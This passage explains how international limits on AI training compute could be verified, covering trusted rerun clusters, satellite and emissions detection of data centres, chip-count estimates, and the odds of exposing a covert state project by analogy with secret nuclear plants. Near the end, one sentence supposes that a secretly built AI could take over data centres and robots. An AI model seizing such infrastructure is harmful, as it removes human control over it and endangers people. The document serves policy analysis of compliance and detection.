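Baker and colleagues propose using a small cluster of trusted computers for this. Engineers from both sides would inspect the cluster beforehand and guard it afterwards, perhaps inside the owner's data centre. The secret files would go into the cluster, which would repeat the chosen parts of the work and output only a short result, such as whether the work matched the declaration, so no foreign inspector would see the weights. Repeating 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips would take about 1,000 trusted chips of the same speed. The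 cluster would therefore be much smaller than the site, but still expensive to inspect and guard.

An honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different rounding errors. If inspectors allow for such differences, they also leave a cheat some room to disguise other work. Baker and colleagues examine ways to make inference repeat exactly, and they list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem. The chips in the trusted cluster could also have hidden flaws, although both sides could examine a thousand chips far more closely than a million.

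Until someone builds and tests such a system, the simplest thing to verify is that a chip is switched off. An inspector can confirm this with a power meter and a seal, without learning anything about the owner's models, but the owner gets no use from the chips while they are off. The MIRI draft provides for switching chips off where inspectors can't establish that the chips' use is safe.

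## What a large data centre shows to an outside observer

Most methods of checking what chips compute require the owner to let inspectors or their equipment into the building. If a government turns them away, or never declares the site, other countries have to judge it from outside. A large AI data centre is conspicuous because it uses as much electricity as a city and has to release nearly all of it as heat. By December 2026 Epoch AI had used satellite pictures and public documents to locate sites with almost half of the world's AI computing power. But a thousand H100s fit in an ordinary building, where they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Outside observation can therefore help to enforce a limit on the largest runs, but not the lowest limits proposed.

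### Power per chip

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling roughly double that, so a reasonable estimate for a whole site is 1.4 kilowatts per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, needed about 300 megawatts (MW) for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts each. The paper equates the 300 MW with the consumption of 250,000 households, so each chip uses slightly more power than one home.

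| H100s at the site | Power, cooling included | Equivalent in homes | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 117,000 | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | 29 days |
| 100 | 140 kW | 120 | 9½ months |
| 16 | 22 kW | 19 | 5 years |

Sixteen chips, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside a monitored site, draw about as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

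### Signs outside the building

Much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, on the roof or along the walls, because the heat has to leave the building continuously or the chips will overheat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes this equipment as a key reason large sites can be found. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water and have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top.

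Each litre of water that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that removed 140 MW entirely this way would need 58 litres a second, or 5 million litres a day. Somebody has to supply that water, and in cool weather the vapour may be visible above the towers. Air cooling needs far less water but more electricity.

The electricity usually arrives through a substation. In the United States this is typically an open grey lot with transformers, steel frames and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates the owner may put it inside a building, where it is harder to recognise. Rows of diesel generators stand beside the halls in case the supply fails. Some owners also install gas turbines, often to avoid waiting for a large enough grid connection.

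Photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 revealed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the authorities had offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a picture from October showed 12, within the 15 it was by then allowed.

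Satellites can also measure turbine exhaust if there is enough of it. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, xAI's second and much larger site. They averaged hourly satellite readings over two-week periods and subtracted the pollution from before the plant opened. From the start of March to the middle of August 2026, the plant emitted an average of about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, 19 times what they would expect under its permit for permanent turbines. Only 14 of its 69 turbines had equipment to remove these gases.

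The method would have missed a plant that kept to the permit, and would probably also miss a smaller plant whose turbines lacked the equipment. At the rate Gauld and colleagues calculate, 140 MW of such turbines would emit about 130 kilograms an hour, which is less than the margin of error of 220 kilograms an hour on the first two-week detection at Colossus 2.

Construction gives the earliest warning. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs more land than 450 football pitches, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through 18 months of pictures. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project, though nothing in them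 pointed to a data centre. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an inspector could check a declared timetable in the same way. Pictures of the open foundations might also show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install.

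An observer can also learn about a data centre from published documents. Backup generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes the floor plan. Memphis's electricity company published a satellite picture of Colossus marked with a future substation and its capacity, 150 MW. Suppliers and contractors sometimes describe their part in a project to attract similar work.

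Residents who want to stop a data centre are likely to report extra turbines. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points in about half a year. Outsiders can't count on the same help in a country that censors the press and keeps permits secret, but a large site there still needs power and cooling.

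### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI combines these signs to estimate how many chips a site holds. The procedure, described in its *Methodology*, starts with a lead from a news report, a permit or another database. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, analysts searched pictures of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

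The analysts then obtain pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, sharp enough to count the fans on a chiller. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and measure their size. They use specifications for hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit of that size can remove. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

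The next step is to estimate the IT power, meaning the power that reaches the computers:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. If it were 10%, the Omaha building would have about 191 MW of IT power. To estimate the whole building's power demand, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

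An observer can estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Where Epoch AI lacks a data sheet for the server, it multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74. On that basis, an H100 would need 1.22 kilowatts, and the Omaha building could hold about 157,000 of them.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. Google uses its own chips there, and satellites cannot photograph them. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. This inference is a weak point in the estimate, because newer chips do far more work with the same power.

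The power estimates have been quite accurate so far. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it could compare its results with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were 77% to 118% of that estimate. These comparisons make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had adjusted the model to fit the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

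The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, which they recognised as impossible for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

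An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a large site from a very large one, but it is too imprecise to check a declaration closely. For a site with 100,000 H100s, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000. An outside observer would probably not notice if the owner declared 100,000 and installed 120,000, and the extra 20,000 chips could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half.

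### How much of the world Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The range is wide because the total number of chips in use is also an estimate. The nearly 100 sites on the map have a combined capacity of about 20,000 MW, almost twice New York City's peak electricity demand.

Epoch AI's coverage was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It tripled in a year because Epoch AI examined more sites, which suggests that many of the missing sites are unexamined rather than hidden. Epoch AI also concentrates on the biggest data centres and leaves out most that opened before 2024, so the unmapped 54% does not measure what a determined search would miss.

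Sites below 100 MW are a more serious gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that there are many of them and that together they could hold a lot of computing power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100 MW supports about 71,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in seven months.

Most of the mapped sites are in the United States. Sites in China are harder to map because Epoch AI has fewer permits and company documents to compare with the pictures, and many candidate sites to check. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China in 2023, most of which presumably did ordinary computing.

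Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates what analysts can learn about a data centre from outside and what they have to assume. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The analysts judged the first building to be operating in June 2025, when it was structurally complete and coloured smears in images showed that some of the cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above its towers. They judged a second building to be in use that May, partly because cars had parked outside. They excluded one zone of the campus because it has too little cooling for AI work.

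Epoch AI estimates 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, or 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The pictures don't show how many racks are full, so Epoch AI assumed 76%, the reported rate for the whole district. If every rack were full, the site would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Who uses a site can be just as uncertain. At Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* finds 123,000 H100-equivalents that "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

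Together these two sites have about a tenth as much computing power as China probably had in total at the end of 2025. A foreign government could watch both closely and still know little about where the rest was.

### Watching a known site and finding a new one

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit with long experience of interpreting pictures of nuclear sites, thinks satellites are better at following construction than at finding data centres from scratch. Its study describes the visible features of sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, with Ajman and Colossus as worked examples, but does not try to count such sites. The federation warns that even at sites this large, the buildings may look too generic for an analyst to pick out without a lead. Epoch AI's experience in Mississippi fits this view, since its analysts already knew which county to search.

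A finished site also changes very little. An ordinary photograph shows a chiller but usually doesn't show whether it is running, unless there are clues such as moving fans or vapour. Thermal cameras can help because they record heat from surfaces. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite whose thermal images have pixels 3.5 metres across. That should be fine enough to show which chillers or transformers in a row are warm, but it is too coarse to count the small fans on a chiller.

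SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal pictures can show a site starting work days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu sells the pictures to investors and gives no error rate. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where the picture shows which parts of the electrical yard are under load. A warm transformer looks much the same whether the computers it powers are mining bitcoin or training a model.

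### The smallest site that stands out

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for 10,000 H100 chips at the paper's figure of 1 kilowatt each, or about 7,000 at 1.4 kilowatts each.

An outside observer can look for cooling equipment that seems too large for the building. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers. A row of towers beside a building that small is unusual: in the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with around 1,000 chips can instead use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with air-conditioning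 units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Joshua Clymer's test of automatic detection gave a similar result. His program, which looks for data centres in satellite pictures, found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is weak evidence for an exact limit. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

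A violator with 7,000 H100s would use just under 10 MW, the power at which a site begins to stand out. They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in four days and 10²⁵ in six weeks, and could reach about 2×10²⁵ in three months. So satellites alone could not enforce the MIRI draft's limit or the 10²⁵ pause in the American bill. But a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in three months would need 160,000 H100s and about 224 MW, more than twenty times the 10 MW threshold.

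Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a firm ceiling on training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Outside observation would be a useful check on compliance with the two highest ceilings. To enforce the lower two, an authority would have to rely mainly on sales records, searches and informants.

### More computing from the same power

These figures will change as newer chips do more operations per unit of energy. The table compares four cases from Epoch AI's data, in H100-equivalents. The last two columns add 20% for cooling to the IT power and show what would fit in a 10 MW site.

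| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power for each | Number that fits in 10 MW | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW | 4,000 | 10 weeks |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW | 7,000 | 6 weeks |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW | 9,800 | 4 weeks |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.44 kW | 19,000 | 2 weeks |

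Data centres that use Huawei's chips are the easiest to spot, because they need more electricity for the same amount of computing. Horinger needs two and a half times as much as Colossus 2, so a violator who could get only Chinese chips would have to build a more conspicuous site. By 2028, if Google's plans hold, the best American-designed chips may need only about a fifth as much electricity as Huawei's do now for the same computing.

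Pilz and colleagues found that the computing per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the power needed for a given amount of computing halves about every 28 months. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need 32 MW after five years, instead of 140 MW. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a three-month run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP takes about 160 MW, and at the same rate of improvement it would fit within 10 MW in nine or ten years. It could happen sooner if Google's projection is right.

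The biggest sites are becoming easier to see, so observers will have little trouble finding the industry's leaders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing has doubled every seven months. The difficulty is that smaller and smaller sites can exceed a fixed FLOP limit.

### Telling AI from other heavy users of power

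A heavy, steady demand for electricity doesn't prove that a site is doing AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten mention aluminium smelters, chip fabs, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, all of which may draw power around the clock. The United States government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, half the total for all the AI sites on Epoch AI's map. The largest mines have capacities of up to 500 MW.

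Factories and warehouses are the easiest to rule out. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, and the Federation of American Scientists says that a big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they also house computers that need power and cooling. Many have no backup generators, since a miner loses only some income during an interruption, but an AI company could also go without them if it can restart its training run.

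Ordinary cloud data centres resemble AI sites most closely. They have the same equipment but usually less power and cooling per square metre of floor, and Epoch AI's analysts used this difference to exclude one zone at Horinger. Electricity records may also help. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's effect on power supply, notes that large training runs keep demand high for long periods, unlike typical cloud computing or storage. But an outsider needs the electricity company's cooperation to see those records, and many sites mix both kinds of work.

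*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes an attempt to identify AI data centres automatically, using a model trained on public information about data centres, including their infrastructure. The researchers had confirmed examples of AI sites but no reliable examples of non-AI sites, because few owners say that a site is for AI, and a site may still be for AI if its owner doesn't say so. They use the model to find likely candidates, which somebody then has to check.

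None of these studies measures how often observers mistake an innocent site for an AI data centre. Clymer's test, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it, shows what the program missed but not how many false alarms it raised. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when there are many candidate sites. A method that found every hidden site but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce about 32 false alarms among China's 633 large data centres. Inspectors could visit all of the flagged sites if China let them in.

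An observer looking for a cluster of about a hundred chips would have to pick it out from ordinary commercial customers that use around 100 kilowatts, and the United States alone has millions of them. A 5% error would mean at least 50,000 false alarms for every million buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider rogue data centres so difficult to detect that they recommend tracking the chips instead.

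## How likely a hidden data centre is to be found

A government that wanted to break a limit on AI training could build a data centre in secret. No such limit exists yet, so nobody has tested how well this would work. The closest evidence comes from secret nuclear plants. Foreign governments found most of the known ones, but often only after several years. A hidden data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips would probably take about as long to find. That might be soon enough to stop a project that needed a decade to reach superintelligence, but it would be far too late to stop a few hundred chips from passing 10²⁴ FLOP in three months.

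### Ways to find a hidden site

A state can put a data centre underground or on a military base, pass it off as an ordinary one, or divide the chips among smaller sites. It can also use secrecy laws and its police to stop people from talking. These measures limit what satellites and journalists can learn, but the state still has to get the chips, pay for the site and employ people to build and run it.

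Other states can look for traces of this work by national technical means, their own ways of observing a country without its consent. The term entered arms control in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other means of observation, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. An agreement on AI training could include the same promise, so that a government would be in breach if it disguised a data centre, even before it had trained anything there.

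*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten ways to check compliance. A state can use some of them alone, including satellite pictures, rewards for whistleblowers, and analysis of electricity use, customs records and payments. The others need access to the site or special hardware in it, so they are little use against an undeclared site.

The chips for a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $16 billion at the price of H100 servers in the MIRI draft. The site would need about 260 megawatts with the chips that Google plans to use in 2028, or 1,260 megawatts with Huawei's 2026 chips. Companies would have to supply transformers, cooling units and cable on that scale, and an intelligence agency may have a source in one of them. American and British agencies had penetrated the network supplying Libya's secret nuclear programme, and in 2003 they intercepted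 a shipload of centrifuge parts. Libya gave up the programme two months later. China would be harder to catch this way because it can buy most of what a data centre needs from its own companies.

The chance of discovery also rises with the number of people involved, though no one can measure this effect well. Suppose 1,000 people know what the site is for. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%, rising to 63% if each has a one in 1,000 chance. Intelligence agencies may also intercept messages between staff and contractors, even if no one decides to betray the project.

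Missing chips can suggest that a hidden site exists without showing where it is. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in North Korea. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When they asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good grounds for suspicion but still did not know how much plutonium there was.

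Chip accounts would be less precise than those samples. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, 500,000 would be 0.25% of them. An error of one percentage point in a factory's reported yield could hide more than 250,000 H100-equivalents in a year.

A challenge inspection lets one country demand access to a suspected site in another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, any member can request one, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. The MIRI draft instead requires its council to agree by consensus before inspectors can go. Yet no member of the chemical treaty requested a challenge inspection in at least its first 25 years. A government that requests one needs to know where to send the inspectors, may have to reveal how it came to suspect the site, and will look foolish if they find nothing.

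### Does size make secrecy hopeless?

Many people think a large AI data centre is too big to hide. Astral Codex Ten relies on this argument to explain how Plan A would find most of the world's existing chips.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a determined state to do better than that, though with much smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide one if it already had the chips. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts each, enough for such a cluster. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use when they wrote, so inspectors who searched every data centre would spend most of their time in buildings with no AI chips. Some of those buildings run governments'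 classified networks, and their owners would resist inspection for reasons unrelated to AI.

This is why Scher and Thiergart put chip tracking first, with fewer than 20 factories to watch, and treat monitoring data centre construction as a second source of evidence.

Much of this disagreement is about size. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and 10²⁵ in two months, but would need eight years to reach 5×10²⁶. A single cluster that small is therefore a serious problem only for the lower limits. Such clusters would matter more for the highest limit if a state could make many of them work together.

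The two sides disagree about larger sites. Scher and Thiergart think that secretly arranging hundreds of megawatts would be difficult but feasible for a state, since governments already run large power sources. They also think it would be fairly easy to disguise an AI data centre's cooling equipment as that of an ordinary data centre. They may be right about this, but the site would still have to release its heat. At several hundred megawatts, a state could more realistically hope to mislead outsiders about the site's purpose than to keep them from seeing it.

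Baker and colleagues are also cautious. They separate the search for hidden data centres from checks on known ones, and expect inspectors to struggle with well-hidden sites. They list satellite pictures among the less robust methods that could supplement their six layers. They also suggest that an agreement could define failure to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, as nuclear rules do in some cases, so that the accusing government would not have to prove what was in the building.

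Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they argue that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But their scheme depends on equipment installed in the data centres, so it would not help much with a data centre that other states don't know about.

### Plan A's estimate of a covert project

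*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out Plan A, tries to calculate how much a secret state project could achieve. In one branch, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 in the scenario, and roughly half are used for AI research, or about 200 for each one in the hidden project.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. A reader quotes the supplement's estimate in the discussion of *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*,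 a follow-up post by the project.

The supplement's median is reportedly 1.5 million, three times the 500,000 in the scenario's branch. One of the plan's authors notes that this median does not yet allow for the chance that somebody detects the project. The 500,000 is therefore best read as one plausible case. That figure is also lower than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, although many of those chips would be badly out of date by 2029.

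The authors think a project this size would very likely be detected, but *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and still has "substantial uncertainty". In the scenario, confidence that no covert project remains becomes very high by 2040, because governments by then have reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without exposing its secrets. Neither technology exists in the form the plan requires, and the paper recommends developing both faster.

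The plan therefore relies heavily on the hidden project being slow. It predicts that AI systems will take over more and more of AI research, so that progress will depend on how much computing power is available to run those systems and test their ideas. Its best estimate is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make this process six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

Cutting research computing to one two-hundredth amounts to a little more than two tenfold cuts. If the same rule held throughout, a project with that share would progress about 60 times more slowly than everyone else together could at full speed, with an interval of about 18 to 120 times. The rule was proposed for a single tenfold cut, and nobody knows whether it holds for larger ones. Astral Codex Ten reports a more modest conclusion from the research project, that a hidden 1.5% of computing power would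 need somewhat more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

This slowness would not keep the project below a training threshold. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in a month, and it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. This is a smaller problem for Plan A than for the MIRI draft, because Plan A allows large training runs and aims mainly to prevent a sudden advance beyond them.

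Some critics think the estimate exaggerates the danger. One puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70%, in a world where the great powers feared AI enough to have dismantled their chip factories. The same critic doubts that either power would start such a project, because its leaders would fear the result. The critic also points out that AI chips may mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed more than ten years would have to replace its whole stock at least once, which would give other governments another chance to notice missing chips. One reply to the argument about motives is that leaders who feared AI would still be tempted, because each of two rivals could gain an advantage by secretly going slightly above the limit, however low it was set.

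Other objections are that a covert project could move faster than Plan A assumes, because it could use the AI research published under the plan and might also work out methods that the agreement forbids. Plan A gives this as its reason for increasing legal computing power while holding back new methods, since a hidden team can copy a published method but not a data centre. The hidden team must also be prevented from stealing a finished model, which would spare it the training run. The scenario assumes that governments can eventually agree on whether their protections against such theft are good enough, and acknowledges that it relies on this assumption to some extent.

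People also disagree about whether a world with many legal chips is safer. A covert project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage over rivals with millions, but might have a large one if everyone else had given up their chips. But a secretly built AI could do more damage in a world full of data centres and robots that it might take over. Those who have modelled such situations do not think the answer is obvious.

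### What happened with secret nuclear plants

Nuclear programmes are a useful comparison because they are large technical projects that several governments have hidden from rivals who were looking for them. The start dates in these five cases are approximate, and intelligence agencies may have known about a site before the public did.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | 1982 | 1991 | A defector and then inspectors, after the Gulf War |
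| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group announced it |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006, perhaps earlier | September 2009 | American, British and French intelligence |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

Iraq is the clearest failure of detection. International inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre in the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists worked secretly in other buildings there. Iraq also built a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya and disguised its power supply, so foreign analysts learned little from photographs of the buildings. After Iraq lost the war in 1991, a defector described the equipment. Inspectors then photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Without the war, the programme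 might have stayed secret for longer.

The two Iranian plants were found before they had enriched any uranium. American agencies probably knew about Natanz before the opposition group revealed it, and officials said in 2009 that they had watched Fordow for several years. American analysts noticed a strange building in the desert at Al Kibar well before they could tell what it was for. Photographs from inside, which Israel reportedly obtained in early 2007, showed a reactor close to completion, and Israel bombed it that September.

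North Korea's case is less reassuring. By 2002 the United States had concluded from North Korean purchases that the country was working on enrichment. Yongbyon was one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world, but American scientists who visited in 2010 were astonished to find a modern hall there with what their hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had photographed the building many times. Analysts publicly identified another suspected plant, at Kangson, in 2018, about 16 years after work on it began.

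The five sites in the table stayed secret for a combined total of about 20 years, and outsiders found four of them, or one for every five years of secrecy. Including Kangson, with its discovery dated to when it became public, lowers the rate to about one every seven years. Both rates are very rough. The true rate could be higher, since agencies often keep their discoveries secret, or lower, since the calculation leaves out any site that nobody has found.

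An agency looking for hidden data centres must also avoid false accusations. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations, an American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly because of weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended. An agency that responds to missed sites by lowering its standard of evidence will accuse more innocent governments.

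In some ways a big AI data centre should be easier to find than a centrifuge plant. A small centrifuge plant probably needs less electricity than a thousand H100s, while a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents needs as much as a city. The data centre also takes thousands of people to build, and its most important parts, like those of centrifuges, come from a few factories. Several discoveries of secret nuclear sites began with purchases or with people who talked.

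Other differences favour the side that is hiding. Enrichment plants can leave uranium particles that inspectors can detect even years later by swabbing surfaces, but a data centre leaves no such residue. It also looks like hundreds of legitimate data centres, whereas a centrifuge hall in the desert has no innocent explanation. The international nuclear inspectorate has decades of experience and the right to visit declared sites in most countries, and an AI inspectorate would start with neither. Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea were also much weaker than the countries watching them. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran in secret for nearly two decades, may be a better guide to what a great power can hide.

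The products differ as well. A country needs a large amount of enriched uranium for a bomb, and destroying the enrichment plant stops it from making more. A trained model is a file, so finding and destroying the data centre a week after the training run ends will not undo the training.

### Chances over time

Suppose a hidden site can be exposed in five ways: through its suppliers, its funding, its staff, its communications or the missing chips. Assume that each has a 20% chance of exposing it in a year, and that success or failure in one has no effect on the others. The site stays secret for a year only if all five fail:

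chance of exposure in one year = 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If each of the five sources of evidence has a 20% chance of exposing a hidden data centre in any given year, the chance of exposure within three years is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. This figure assumes that the five are independent. But one competent security service may protect the suppliers, staff and communications together, and a state that makes all its own equipment eliminates both the customs records and much of the financial evidence.

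To allow for this, suppose that half the hidden sites are careless and the other half careful. Each clue has a 35% yearly chance of exposing a careless site and a 5% chance of exposing a careful one. The average is still 20%, but the chance of exposure within three years falls to 77%. A careful site would have nearly an even chance of lasting that long. In the worst case, all five clues succeed or fail together, so having five is no better than having one.

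| Time the site must stay secret | Independent clues | Careful and careless sites | Clues that all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% | 24% | 5% |
| 1 year | 67% | 56% | 20% |
| 25 months | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 3 years | 96% | 77% | 49% |
| 10 years | over 99% | 96% | 89% |

The nuclear cases, with about one discovery in five years, come closest to the last column. This is a good reason not to rely on the first column, though it does not prove that the clues were fully dependent, since each may have been weaker than 20%.

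Dependence between the clues also makes finding nothing less reassuring for governments. A government might start by putting the chance that its rival has a hidden site at 10%. After three years without any sign of one, it should lower that estimate to 0.4% if the clues are independent, but only to 2.5% if some sites are careful. Further years without a sign would lower the estimate more slowly, because any site that had stayed hidden this long would almost certainly be a careful one.

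Whether these chances are good enough depends on the breakout time. A state that already had 320 H100s could put them in an existing building and pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. The table gives at most a 24% chance of finding it in time, and even that is too high, because such a small cluster needs few staff and suppliers. A new site for 500,000 H100-equivalents might take two years to build, if the state worked as fast as OpenAI's builders in Abilene, and a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would take another month. The chance of exposure over those 25 months is 37% to 90%. If the state then needed ten years of research to reach superintelligence, the chance of exposure over those ten years would be at least 89%.

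Exposure here means that somebody obtains a convincing clue. Governments may then take months to confirm it and agree on what it means. At Al Kibar, identifying the reactor after the building was noticed took longer than the three months that the small cluster would need. A state can also shorten the period in which it risks exposure by building the site and collecting the chips before an agreement begins, while the work is still legal. Other governments then lose the two years in which a hidden project is easiest to notice.

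### Gathering intelligence before an agreement

For this reason, several proposals call for governments to start collecting information on computing power now. Scher and Thiergart want large providers to report where their AI data centres are, inspectors to check those reports, and officials to get better information about the chip supply chain. They also want governments to start encouraging universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres before any agreement requires it. And they advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where they would be most reluctant to admit inspectors in future.

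Starting to count chips early is especially valuable because the industry is growing so fast. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it reaches Plan A's 200 million by the start of 2029, nearly 90% of those chips will have been sold after 2025. If growth is steady and governments wait until 2028 to begin counting, almost half of the 2029 stock will already have been sold. The AI Futures Project assumes that a cheat would begin diverting chips a year before the deal, so records that began with the deal would miss the most important period.

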